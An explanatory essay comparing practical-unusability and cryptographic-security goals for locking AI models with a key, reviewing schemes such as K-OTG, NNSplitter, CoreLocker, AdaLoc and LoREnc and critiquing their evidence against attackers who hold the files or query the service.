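# Practical unusability and cryptographic security as goals for locking AI models with a key

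## What it means to lock a model with a key

A locked AI model works properly only for someone who holds a secret, called the key. Without the key, the model's output should be useless. The key can be a string of characters sent with a request, a list of numbers missing from the stored file, a permutation that puts shuffled numbers back in order, or an ordinary encryption key.

Designers of such locks have pursued two different goals. Some aim at *practical unusability*, and support their claim with tests showing that the model's output without the key is too poor to be useful. Others aim at *cryptographic security*, which means a proof that no attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible chance of getting past the lock. A middle position relies on processors that hide part of their contents even from the machine's owner. Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform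 Gating (K-OTG)*, proposes a lock for language models that aims at practical unusability, and describes it as access control rather than cryptographic secrecy. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, aim at cryptographic security, and criticize existing schemes for releasing protected models because they "provide only informal security guarantees".

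### Why owners want locks

The most obvious motive for locking a model is money. Training a good model takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023) point out in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* that anyone who lacks these, or would rather not pay the licence fee, has a reason to steal one. An owner can use a hidden watermark to prove theft, but only after learning of it or at least suspecting it, whereas a lock should make the stolen copy useless from the start. More recently, *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts developers' models among their valuable assets and lists model locking among the ways to protect them.

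An owner can keep control of a model by running it on a private server and letting customers send requests through an API, an interface for other people's programs. Yang and colleagues observe that this forces customers to hand their private data to the service, while publishing the model outright protects their privacy but gives up the owner's control. A lock offers a way to avoid this tradeoff, because the owner can distribute the model file and still decide who gets the key.

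Locks also let an owner sell tiers of service from one model. Khan assigns separate keys to general use, programming and mathematics. Tiers can also differ in speed. TaylorMLP, a scheme that Yang and colleagues examine, makes the released model up to eight times slower, partly to distinguish a free version from an authorized one.

The remaining motive is safety. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that a developer should let people use a model's safe capabilities without making the dangerous ones widely available. This is difficult once the developer releases the model file, because anyone who has it can copy it, alter it and use it for any purpose, and the developer cannot take it back. Shevlane therefore prefers to keep models on the developer's servers and calls control over a model on the user's own hardware "an uphill struggle". Shevlane describes licence keys and encrypted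 weights as partial remedies for cases where the model has to run locally, such as in a self-driving car that may lose its connection.

How strong a lock needs to be depends on which of these motives the owner has. A pirate with a badly degraded copy has little to sell, so the owner may not mind the loss. But if the lock guards a capability that could help someone do serious harm, one successful attacker may be enough to defeat its purpose, because that attacker can share the unlocked copy with everyone else.

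### What there is to lock

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by, and training adjusts them until the outputs are right. A language model with three billion weights is stored as a file of three billion numbers and a short description of the order in which to use them. That description, called the architecture, is often public, so most of the work that Lederer and colleagues survey focuses on protecting the weights.

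Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. As the network reads, it represents each position in the text by a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and each layer of the network revises that list. After the last layer comes the *output layer*, which turns the final hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. In symbols close to Khan's:

z = hWᵀ + b

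Here h is the final hidden state, W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, b is an offset that many models leave out, and z is the list of scores. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, the program picks the next token, and the process repeats. Every score depends on h, so scrambling h just before the scores are computed is enough to ruin the output, even when all the weights are intact. Corrupting the weights would also ruin the output.

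*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on new data, usually in smaller steps than in the original training. It takes far less computation than training a model from scratch. Owners use it to install locks and watermarks, and attackers use it to try to remove them.

A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune a model by training relatively few numbers. The weight matrix W stays fixed, and training produces a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, so the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with about 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. The adapter's owner can store it in a small separate file.

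*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A value of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Khan measured 25.92 for an unmodified Llama 3.2 model with three billion weights, on a small sample of Wikipedia text. Guessing uniformly at random gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which exceeds 100,000 for many current models, and a model that is confidently wrong does even worse. Perplexity does not measure how much work it would take to repair the model, which is where practical unusability and cryptographic security differ.

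### One file encrypted, one file spoiled

Suppose an owner has a file of a billion weights and makes two locked versions. For the first, the owner encrypts the whole file with AES, the standard cipher, under a random 128-bit key. For the second, the owner finds a hundred weights that strongly affect the output, overwrites them with wrong values, and keeps the original values as the key. Anyone who loads either file without the key gets rubbish, so both locks would pass a test of output quality.

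The obvious way to attack the encrypted file is to try keys. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2017) suggests 10,000 computers running for 10 years as an upper limit for a patient and wealthy attacker. If each computer tried a billion keys a second, together they would cover about one key in 10¹⁷. Cleverer attacks might exist, but for some standard ways of using a cipher, cryptographers have proved that any feasible attack on the encrypted file would give a feasible attack on the cipher itself. AES has withstood a quarter of a century of expert attempts to break it. The owner's security argument therefore covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided that the well-studied assumption that AES is secure holds.

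There is no such argument for the spoiled file. An attacker doesn't need to guess which hundred of its billion numbers were changed, so the file isn't secure just because there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ ways to choose them. The false values might stand out from their neighbours, or some fine-tuning on ordinary text might make the model usable again without restoring the original numbers. These attacks might well fail, and the owner could try each of them and report that it did, but the next attacker may try something else. Cryptographers learned from a much older example that a large number of possible keys doesn't guarantee security. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but hobbyists break it by counting which letters occur most often.

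### How cryptography makes "secure" precise

In the preface to an earlier draft of their textbook, Boneh and Shoup (2016) warn that no amount of ordinary software testing will uncover a vulnerability in a cryptographic system. They rely instead on mathematical models and proofs, which usually rest on a plausible assumption. Proving a system secure requires a definition of "secure", which is usually stated as a game.

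Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, describes it as a contest between an adversary and a "challenger" who follows fixed rules. The rules settle what the adversary gets to see and what counts as winning. For encryption, the standard game runs as follows:

1. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and gives them to the challenger.
2. The challenger picks a random key, encrypts one of the two, and returns the result.
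3. The adversary answers 0 or 1, as a guess at which message it was.

The adversary's *advantage* is the difference between the probability of answering 1 when the challenger encrypted m₀ and the probability of answering 1 when the challenger encrypted m₁. An adversary who ignores the encrypted text and flips a coin has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A cipher is *semantically secure* if every efficient adversary has only a negligible advantage. This definition is demanding because the adversary may choose the two messages and needs to learn just one bit about them. However, it deliberately requires the messages to have equal length, which allows the cipher to reveal length, so an encrypted model file can still reveal roughly how big the model is.

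"Efficient" and "negligible" each have a working sense and a formal one. In the working sense, an efficient adversary stays within a limit such as the 10,000 computers for 10 years, and a negligible advantage is one too small to matter, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The formal definitions use a *security parameter* n, which Boneh and Shoup liken to a dial. Turning it up makes the system harder to attack, but also makes it slower and its keys longer. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A quantity is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ as n grows. By this standard, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not.

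A proof of cryptographic security must cover every efficient adversary, including those that nobody has invented. Cryptographers write such proofs using a *reduction*, a method for turning any successful attack on one thing into a successful attack on another.

Boneh and Shoup give a simple example. Suppose an attacker can recover a random message from its encryption with probability p. A player can use this attacker in the game above by submitting two random messages, m₀ and m₁, passing the encrypted text to the attacker, and checking whether the answer equals m₀. If the challenger encrypted m₀, the answer matches with probability p. If it encrypted m₁, the attacker has no information about m₀ and can match it only by chance, with probability one over the number of possible messages. The difference between these two probabilities is the player's advantage in the game. So if nobody can win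 the game, nobody can recover messages noticeably better than by chance, whatever method they use.

A reduction can also end in a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Shoup gives the example of ElGamal encryption, which uses powers of a fixed element g in a suitable algebraic group. The receiver picks a secret x and publishes gˣ. To send a message m, the sender picks a random y and transmits gʸ together with the product of m and gˣʸ. The receiver computes gˣʸ from gʸ and x, then divides it out to recover m. An eavesdropper sees only gˣ, gʸ and the product.

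The proof relies on the Decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which says that no efficient algorithm given gˣ and gʸ can tell the true mask gˣʸ from gᶻ, where z is random and unrelated to x and y. If the mask were gᶻ, the message would be multiplied by a completely random element, so the adversary would learn nothing about it and guess right exactly half the time. If the same adversary did noticeably better against the real mask, an efficient algorithm could tell the two masks apart by running the adversary and counting its wins, which the assumption rules out. The adversary's edge over one half therefore equals the advantage of some efficient algorithm against the Decisional Diffie–Hellman problem.

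Nobody has proved that the underlying problem is hard. The proof makes the cipher's security depend on this one public question, which many people have tried to answer. It also covers only attacks that the rules of the security game allow, and Boneh and Shoup caution that a single programming error can undo the most secure design. Yang and colleagues have written games of this type for released model weights.

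### Kerckhoffs's principle

In all of these games, the adversary knows how the system works. This convention goes back to 1883, when August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, in the English version given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Claude Shannon put the principle more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". In its modern form, it holds that security must depend only on the choice of key, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

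The principle is advice about what to rely on, and it doesn't require anyone to publish a design. Any secret may leak, so Petitcolas concludes that a system should have few secrets and that they should be easy to replace. A 128-bit key meets the second condition, but a trick built into a product's structure does not, because once it is known, every copy is exposed.

For a locked model, the principle means assuming an *adaptive attacker*, who has read the paper, has the code, knows which layer the lock affects, and designs the attack accordingly, but doesn't have the key. The second half of the advice is somewhat harder to follow once the weights are released, because an owner can choose a new key for the next release, but the old key still opens the files people already have.

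### Three attackers

Knowing the design is different from having access to the model. Three degrees of access recur in the literature on locks, although writers do not always say which one they mean.

A *prompt-only attacker* can only send inputs to a model that someone else is running and read the outputs, as a stranger using an API would. Khan assumes this kind of attacker, who may send any prompt but has no control over the secret on the server. A paying customer has the same kind of access but gets better answers, and could collect them to train a *surrogate model*, a working substitute for the original.

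A *file-holding attacker* has the locked weights and can study, change and retrain them for as long as they like, but has never seen the model run with the key. This could be someone who downloads a locked release, or a thief who copies the file from a server where the key was not stored. Lederer and colleagues mean this attacker when they describe access control as making a model useless even to a person with "a full and exact copy".

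A *device-owning attacker* controls the machine on which the model runs with its key in use. This attacker is usually a customer who has bought the right to run the model on a phone, in a car or on a company's own servers, and wants to take more than the licence allows. The key, or something that serves the same function, must be present in the machine whenever the model runs. Unlike the file-holding attacker, the customer can also query the unlocked model and record its outputs.

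## The case for practical unusability, and K-OTG as an example

The case for practical unusability starts from prompt-only attackers. Anyone who can reach a chat window can be one, and very few of these people know how to break a cipher. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes chatbot companies that could sell features such as mathematics or programming as paid extras. Such a lock has to keep out the company's own free-tier customers, who will probably either pay or give up when they get a refusal. A proof that the lock would hold against 10,000 computers for 10 years adds little against such customers.

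This argument assumes that unskilled people don't get help. He and colleagues list credential sharing among the threats a lock must withstand, and passing on a key takes no technical knowledge. One skilled user can also publish a method for others to copy.

### The price of a proof

Encrypting a stored model file takes very little computation, but an ordinary program needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. *Fully homomorphic encryption* avoids this by letting a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Its security rests on a stated hardness assumption, but it is very slow. The implementation in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for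 a similar prompt on the same model to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight workstation cards.

Those times cover only reading the prompt. Writing the answer takes longer, because the model produces one token at a time. The fastest configuration in *Cachemir* (2026) took 1.61 minutes per token with the same eight-billion-weight Llama model, and the range in *ROSETTA* (2026) is 1.3 to 6.8 minutes. At 1.61 minutes per token, a 300-token answer would take about eight hours.

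An owner who accepted this overhead might still not have a locked model. Fan and colleagues encrypt the customer's prompt but leave the weights unencrypted on the server, and they state that they don't protect the weights. Other protocols hide both the weights and the prompt. Yang and colleagues estimate that these protocols need orders of magnitude more resources than running the model normally, so for now they can't be used to run language models in real time or at large scale.

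Another route would be to turn the model into a program that people can run but not take apart. Cryptographers pursue a version of this called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which means that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a much faster method but still describes the field as "far from practical". The 2026 roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to make obfuscation usable, targets programs that take at least 64 bits of input. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes 17 bits, so a 64-bit input would hold a prompt of three tokens.

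### What a cheap lock can achieve

Designers who aim for practical unusability accept a more modest goal in return for speed. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) leaves the weights unencrypted and does not claim cryptographic confidentiality. It aims to give people without the key "lower utility, harder exploitation, or clearly worse outputs". A lock can meet this goal partially, so it can be worth having even if a determined expert could defeat it.

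The economics can favour the owner too. In *Secure Your Model*, Tang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) trained language models to respond only to prompts containing a secret key, and reported that attempts to bypass this lock damaged the models' performance. An attacker therefore spends effort to get a worse product, which has to compete with models that anyone can download for free. If breaking the lock costs more than the result is worth, most people with a commercial motive won't try.

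However, a lightweight lock can fail to spoil the output. SpanKey adds a secret list of numbers, the key, to the values inside a neural network as it runs (another version multiplies them). Yan first trained the networks only with correct keys, hoping that they would depend on the key. A network that recognizes handwritten digits was right 99.3% of the time with a correct key or no key, and 99.2% with a wrong one. On small colour photographs, a wrong key cut accuracy from 84.4% to 31.7%, but leaving the key out made no difference. Yan calls this *key absorption*. During training, the network adapts to the key until its presence hardly matters.

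Yan's remedy was to train the networks explicitly on what to do when the key is wrong or missing. In one version, the network gets an extra output that means "reject". Khan had already built similar training into K-OTG, which appeared in December 2025.

### How K-OTG works

K-OTG uses both a refusal that the model learns in training and a scrambler just before the output layer. Khan sorts the training questions by keyword into the three roles that have their own keys (general, programming and mathematics). Each question appears twice in the training data, once with the role's key before it and the proper answer after it, and once with no key and a fixed *block marker* in place of the answer.

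The model learns from both copies by ordinary next-token prediction. Khan trains low-rank adapters and doesn't change the base model, which is compressed to four bits per weight. The keys are plain strings encoded as ordinary tokens, so they don't show up in the vocabulary files.

When a request arrives at the finished service, the software around the model supplies the role, or else the program looks for a key in the prompt. Khan recommends the first option. The program also draws a *nonce*, a random value for this request only. It feeds the role and the nonce into HMAC-SHA256, a standard function that mixes them with a secret stored on the server. Without the secret, the result looks random. The program uses it as the seed for generating a matrix T:

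T = P S H(v₁) … H(vₖ)

With the hidden state h written as a row, hT applies these factors from left to right. P is a permutation, which puts the entries of h in a different order. S flips the signs of some of them. Each H(v) is a *Householder reflection*, which acts like a mirror standing at right angles to a random direction v of length 1:

H(v) = I − 2vvᵀ

A reflection changes h into h − 2(h·v)v, where h·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. This mixes the entries together, which permutations and sign flips can't do. Khan uses three reflections, which take little compute because the program never has to write out the full matrix. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, they take about 25,000 multiplications, while multiplying by a general 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would take 16.8 million.

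All these steps preserve lengths and angles, so T loses no information, and anyone who knows the factors can undo them in reverse order:

T⁻¹ = H(vₖ) … H(v₁) S P⁻¹

Sign flips and reflections need no separate inverse, since doing either twice changes nothing.

In Khan's formula, the output layer receives hT⁻¹ if the request has the right key. If the request has no key, the output layer receives h multiplied by a fixed "public" transform of the same general kind. In production, though, a request with neither a role nor a key doesn't reach the model, because the server immediately returns the block marker. For authorized requests, the server prevents the model from producing that marker.

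### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the output layer is the identity matrix with no offset, so the scores equal the hidden state. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), the first score is the highest, and the model picks token 1.

Swapping entries 1 and 3 gives (0.5, −1, 2), and then flipping the second sign gives (0.5, 1, 2), so the model picks token 3. Flipping the second sign back and swapping entries 1 and 3 again restores the original scores, (2, −1, 0.5), and the model picks token 1.

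A reflection would add another step. If v points equally along all three axes, reflecting (0.5, 1, 2) subtracts two thirds of the entries' sum from each entry, giving about (−1.83, −1.33, −0.33). This changes every number but keeps the vector's length the same. Applying the same reflection again restores (0.5, 1, 2). In a real model, the hidden state has thousands of entries, and a random transform leaves it with no useful relation to the rows of the output layer.

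### A missing step in the formula

Khan's formula applies T⁻¹ on the authorized path, but neither the formula nor the accompanying algorithms apply T there first. T⁻¹ restores the hidden state only if T has already scrambled it. The appendix correctly proves that T⁻¹T equals the identity, but this doesn't add the missing application of T.

Taken literally, the formula would give authorized users the wrong output. In the three-token example, applying only the inverse to the ordinary hidden state flips the second sign and swaps entries 1 and 3. The result is (0.5, 1, 2), so the authorized user gets token 3 instead of token 1. The model could not learn to produce hidden states that are already scrambled correctly, because T changes with every request and the model does not receive the seed as input.

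Khan's own results suggest that the working program doesn't apply T⁻¹ alone. When the model always chose the highest-scoring token, its outputs for six authorized prompts were identical under five different nonces. This would be very unlikely if the program applied a different T⁻¹ each time with nothing to cancel it. The code may apply T and then T⁻¹, or it may leave authorized hidden states unchanged. Both would produce the same outputs, so Khan's test confirms that the key holder gets the unscrambled model but can't show that the program scrambled and unscrambled anything.

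Khan also describes the unauthorized path inconsistently. In the abstract, each session gets a fresh scrambler, but the formula and the perplexity test use the fixed public transform.

### What Khan measured

Khan tested K-OTG on two models already trained to follow instructions, Llama 3.2 with three billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. The tests used news articles to summarize (XSum), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). ROUGE-L and BLEU measure how closely a summary's wording matches that of a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

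| | Llama, original | Llama, with key | Llama, no key | Qwen, original | Qwen, with key | Qwen, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 25.92 | 31.13 | 1,250,000 | 24.50 | 29.80 | 988,000 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.059 | 0.257 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.265 | 0.000 |
| BLEU | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Mathematics accuracy | 0.944 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| Tokens per second | 23.3 | 13.7 | – | 26.5 | 16.0 | – |

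From these figures Khan concludes that K-OTG achieves "practical unusability without the key", while disclaiming "cryptographic secrecy of content".

Khan also tried each role's prompts with each role's key, and counted how often the output was substantial and suited to the role. Across the two models, the rate was between 91% and 96% with the matching key and at most 10% with another role's key. On Llama, for example, the programming key worked on 93% of programming prompts and 8% of mathematical ones.

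The lock slows the model by about 40%. Khan attributes this to the Python code that carries out the permutation, sign flips and reflections, and expects specialized GPU code to reduce it. A simpler version with fixed matrices was just as slow (13.6 tokens per second on Llama), so the slowdown probably comes more from the extra Python code than from the particular transform. The locked Llama still produces tokens about 1,300 times faster than the encrypted one in *Cachemir*, although *Cachemir* used a larger model and different hardware. This speed advantage is a powerful argument for practical unusability if a company only wants to keep free users away from paid features.

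### What the tests can support

The zeros in the table show little, because the refusal rule alone would produce most of them. A block marker shares no wording with a reference summary and is never the right answer to a mathematics problem, so any program that returned a fixed refusal would score zero on all three measures. The BLEU scores show even less, because Llama also scored 0.000 with the key.

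Yan explains a similar zero in the SpanKey results. When the network sends every request without a key to its reject output, its measured accuracy is zero even if it can still give right answers. Yan recommends measuring successful refusals and degraded answers separately. Khan could do this for K-OTG by switching off the immediate refusal and scoring the answers the scrambled model writes.

Perplexity is the exception, since Khan ran the model to measure it. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 1.25 million is roughly ten times worse than guessing at random, and the model must have been confidently wrong. This could be because the public transform had scrambled its hidden states, or because it had been trained to produce the block marker whenever the key was missing. Even without scrambling, a model that gave the block marker nearly all the probability would give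 ordinary text very little. To separate the two effects, Khan would have to test the locked model without the scrambler and the original model with it, and the paper reports neither test.

The samples are also very small. Khan states that the summary, mathematics and perplexity tests used 20 items each, so that the whole suite could run in under an hour on one GPU. Llama's two mathematics scores, 0.667 and 0.944, aren't possible with 20 problems. They would fit 12 and 17 correct answers out of 18, but Khan doesn't explain why there would be only 18 problems. If those counts are right, the locked model solved five fewer problems than the original even with the key. Khan attributes this drop to the small sample, and Qwen did gain one correct answer out of 20. Chance could well explain both changes, but if so, these tests can't show that the lock leaves mathematical ability intact.

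It is also hard to tell how much the lock itself lowers quality, because Khan compares the locked models with originals that had none of the additional training. That training probably explains why ROUGE-L rose fourfold, and Khan says it also raised perplexity by about a fifth. A fairer comparison would be with a model given the same training on the authorized examples but no lock.

The refusal rule doesn't obviously explain the results for mismatched keys. Training paired each question with its own role's key or with no key, never with another role's key, so it's unclear why the programming key fails on mathematical prompts. The program might scramble according to the prompt's role and unscramble according to the key, but Khan doesn't describe such a step. The paper also doesn't give the number of prompts behind these rates.

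Khan did no red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat the lock, and acknowledges that it would strengthen the evidence. Others who pursue practical protection have done some: Tang and colleagues tried attacks on their key prompts, and He and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of attacks on Locket succeeded. Khan claims protection only against attackers who can do nothing but send prompts, and only while the scrambler stays in place, so even a modest set of hostile prompts would have tested the claim.

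Even then, it isn't clear how much the scrambler contributes. When the service works as Khan describes, requests with neither a role nor a key get the block marker without reaching the model, and for authorized users the transform cancels out. An ordinary password check on the server would produce the same outputs in both cases, without the 40% loss of speed. The scrambler matters only if an unauthorized request gets past the refusal while the scrambler is still running. This might happen with an invented key, because Khan's pseudocode refuses a request only if it has neither a role nor a key. Khan tested the three genuine keys on one another's roles, but reports no test with an invented or slightly altered key.

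## Locks built into the stored weights

K-OTG protects a model only while attackers have to reach it through the owner's server. Someone who copied the model's files could delete the scrambler and run the model without it. Such copying is often easy, because a phone app that runs its own model must include the weights. *CoreLocker* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 1,468 mobile apps in which 41% failed to secure their models against extraction. To make a copied file useless, designers alter the stored weights and withhold what is needed to restore them.

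### Encrypting every weight

An early scheme from the era of small image classifiers, which Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020) presented in *Deep-Lock*, encrypts every weight in the network. A procedure called a key schedule turns one master key into a separate key kᵢ for each weight wᵢ. The owner combines the two with exclusive-or, written ⊕, which flips each bit of the weight wherever the key has a 1. A fixed substitution table, the S-box, then replaces the result with another value:

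wᵢ′ = Sbox[wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ]

To unlock the model, the program looks up wᵢ′ in the reverse table and applies kᵢ again. It does this at every query, with whatever master key the user supplies. A wrong key produces wrong weights. Alam and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary licence key, which the software only checks. An attacker can bypass the check, and the unlocked product then stays in memory, where the attacker can copy it.

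The tests covered three small networks, the largest with 1.25 million weights. The right key preserved the original accuracy. With 100 random wrong keys, accuracy was on average no better than guessing. Retraining the locked networks on 10% of the original training data didn't raise their accuracy above guessing either.

Deep-Lock uses the S-box and key schedule of AES, but that doesn't make it as secure as AES. The S-box is public, so anyone can reverse that step and get wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ, which means the secrecy depends entirely on how unpredictable the kᵢ are. The AES key schedule only needs to supply a handful of round keys for one cipher, and Alam and colleagues give no proof that it can safely supply a million. An owner who wants to encrypt a whole file would do better to use AES itself.

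Encrypted weights still have to exist in unencrypted form somewhere while the model runs, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023) point out in *NNSplitter* that attackers can target them then. The model's owner could hide them in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the device's owner, but on phones this offers only about 10 MB of memory. ResNet-18, a modest image network with 11.17 million weights, needs about 45 MB at four bytes per weight. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection for today's larger models in *LoREnc*: decrypting one on a small device puts the whole unencrypted model into memory and loses the efficiency such devices depend on. Later designers therefore left most of the weights readable and protected only a small part that the model can't work without.

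### Spoiling a few hundred weights

The altered part of the weights can be very small. Zhou and colleagues changed 275 of ResNet-18's 11.17 million weights, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 93.07% to 10.00%, the same as random guessing. When they changed 275 randomly chosen weights instead, accuracy fell only to 91.35%, so nearly all the damage came from which weights they chose.

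NNSplitter first limits the weights it can change to those in a narrow band of values, which for this network is within 0.00008 of −0.0012. These weights are so similar that a single number can replace all the original values, so the key consists of that number and 275 positions, or roughly a kilobyte. A small controller network then selects filters, which are groups of weights that respond to one pattern in an image. An optimizer changes the eligible weights in those filters to make the classification errors as large as possible, with a penalty on the number of changes. The controller's reward increases as accuracy falls, and it keeps trying new filters until accuracy stops falling. The new values must stay within the network's original range so that they don't stand out.

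For an authorized user, most of the computation runs in ordinary memory with the wrong weights, and the TEE uses the key to correct the affected outputs layer by layer.

A drawback of the compact key is that an attacker who found the 275 positions could probably recover nearly all the accuracy by writing zeros there, because the original values were all close to zero. The secrecy therefore depends only on the positions, and an attacker can restore much of a spoiled model's performance by fine-tuning it, without finding them.

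### Removing the strongest neurons

CoreLocker reverses *pruning*, the common practice of shrinking a network by deleting the weights that contribute least. The owner adds up the absolute values of the weights in each neuron or filter, removes the neurons or filters with the highest totals, and keeps them as the key. This requires no training data or search. Wang and colleagues report that removing 5% reduced every network they tested to random guessing, which is 1% accuracy on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. An owner who removes less gets a model that still partly works and could serve as a free version.

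They also cite an estimate that a supercomputer would need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network. Like the count of possible substitution ciphers, this figure applies to a search for the exact original, but an attacker only needs weights that work.

NNSplitter and CoreLocker both rely on the owner not changing the model after locking it. Much of the CoreLocker team returned to this problem in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, November 2025). They locked an image network trained on handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it for other tasks, as an owner might. The older locks mostly stopped working, because fine-tuning adjusted the whole network until it worked without the key.

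The paper's own scheme, AdaLoc, also removes the top 5% of neurons as the key, but all later training changes only the key's weights. To adapt the model to a new task, the owner puts the key back, trains it, and removes it again. Customers then need only the new key values, because the large locked file hasn't changed.

| Accuracy after the update | CIFAR-10, with key | CIFAR-10, no key | CIFAR-100, with key | CIFAR-100, no key |
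|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 94.27% | 93.40% | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 94.27% | 80.07% | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 91.26% | 10.00% | 88.88% | 1.02% |

An attacker with 20% of the training data could fine-tune the AdaLoc network to 26.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. Both are better than chance but far below the network's accuracy with the key.

Because most of the network is frozen, old keys also never expire. A customer whose licence has lapsed can still combine the old key with the unchanged file and run the old version. Anyone can find the key's positions by looking for the zeros, so security depends entirely on the missing values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros are visible, but their analysis excludes attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that attackers know everything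 about the system except the key, including that rule.

The AdaLoc paper offers theorems that it describes as "provable assurances". One bounds how much the outputs can vary once the key is removed, and implies that the bound shrinks with every layer. But smaller outputs can still be useful. If a network divided all its scores by a hundred, the highest would stay the highest and the classification wouldn't change. The theorem also doesn't cover what an attacker might do to the file, as a cryptographic proof would have to. The evidence for AdaLoc is therefore measured accuracy, as with the other locks.

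A key this large would also be awkward for a language model. In a model with eight billion weights, 5% of them is 400 million numbers, or 800 MB at two bytes each.

### LoREnc: removing the main directions

LoREnc, from May 2026, needs fewer secret numbers because it removes a simple pattern that runs through the whole matrix. It uses the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes any weight matrix as a sum of pieces:

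W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece maps one input direction v to one output direction u, and its singular value σ is its strength. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. LoREnc adds up the first few, four by default, to make a low-rank matrix L. The owner publishes only the truncated matrix, W̃ = W − L.

Consider a 2 × 2 matrix with singular values 10 and 1:

- W has rows (6, 0.8) and (8, −0.6).
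- L, the strong piece, has rows (6, 0) and (8, 0).
- W̃, the published remainder, has rows (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.6).

For the input (1, 1), the full matrix gives 6.8 and 7.4, so the second output is larger. The published remainder gives 0.8 and −0.6, so the first output is larger. The remainder's output does not depend on the first input number. Adding L's outputs, 6 and 8, restores 6.8 and 7.4.

In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the four strongest pieces take 32,768 numbers to store, about 0.2% of the original. The owner supplies them through the adapters that authorized users need anyway. If BA is the low-rank adapter for some task, the owner computes L + BA and applies the SVD again. The four strongest pieces of this sum become *restoration keys*, which stay in a TEE. The rest goes onto the device as an adapter of the usual size. A random rotation, which cancels out when the adapter's two matrices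 are multiplied, hides the regular structure that the SVD would otherwise leave behind. During use, the program adds everything together:

W̃ + stored adapter + restoration keys = W + BA

The authorized user gets the same output as from the original model and adapter, apart from rounding errors. The owner doesn't need to retrain anything or access the training data. On a Samsung phone, one block of an image generator took 0.463 seconds instead of 0.462.

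Without the keys, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 120.0 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for Llama 3, but it didn't change when the keys were used. The truncated GPT-2 continued a sentence about a video game by repeating a quotation mark and the word "a".

That output has no commercial value, but both models still predict text far better than random guessing, which would give a perplexity of about 50,000 for GPT-2 and 128,000 for Llama 3. The truncated GPT-2's perplexity is equivalent to choosing the next token from perhaps 150 equally likely options. It can no longer write usable text, but the file still contains much of what the model learned about language.

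How much to remove also depends on the model. Ahn and colleagues removed four pieces from each protected matrix in Sana, a compact image generator, and could still recognize dogs and aeroplanes in its pictures. They had to remove 16 from each matrix to get rid of them. They claim "practical empirical resistance" to known methods of extracting weights, but explicitly do not claim formal cryptographic unrecoverability. Fine-tuning restores some of the quality, and an attacker who knows the design also knows that the missing part is low-rank, which is the kind of correction LoRA learns well.

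### Tiered Language Models: a second arrangement of the same weights

The locks described so far aim to make the published file useless, or at least much worse. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes giving the public a good model and using the key to unlock extra abilities. An owner could then release the weights for research and private use while reserving some abilities, such as advanced virology in the paper's example, for approved users.

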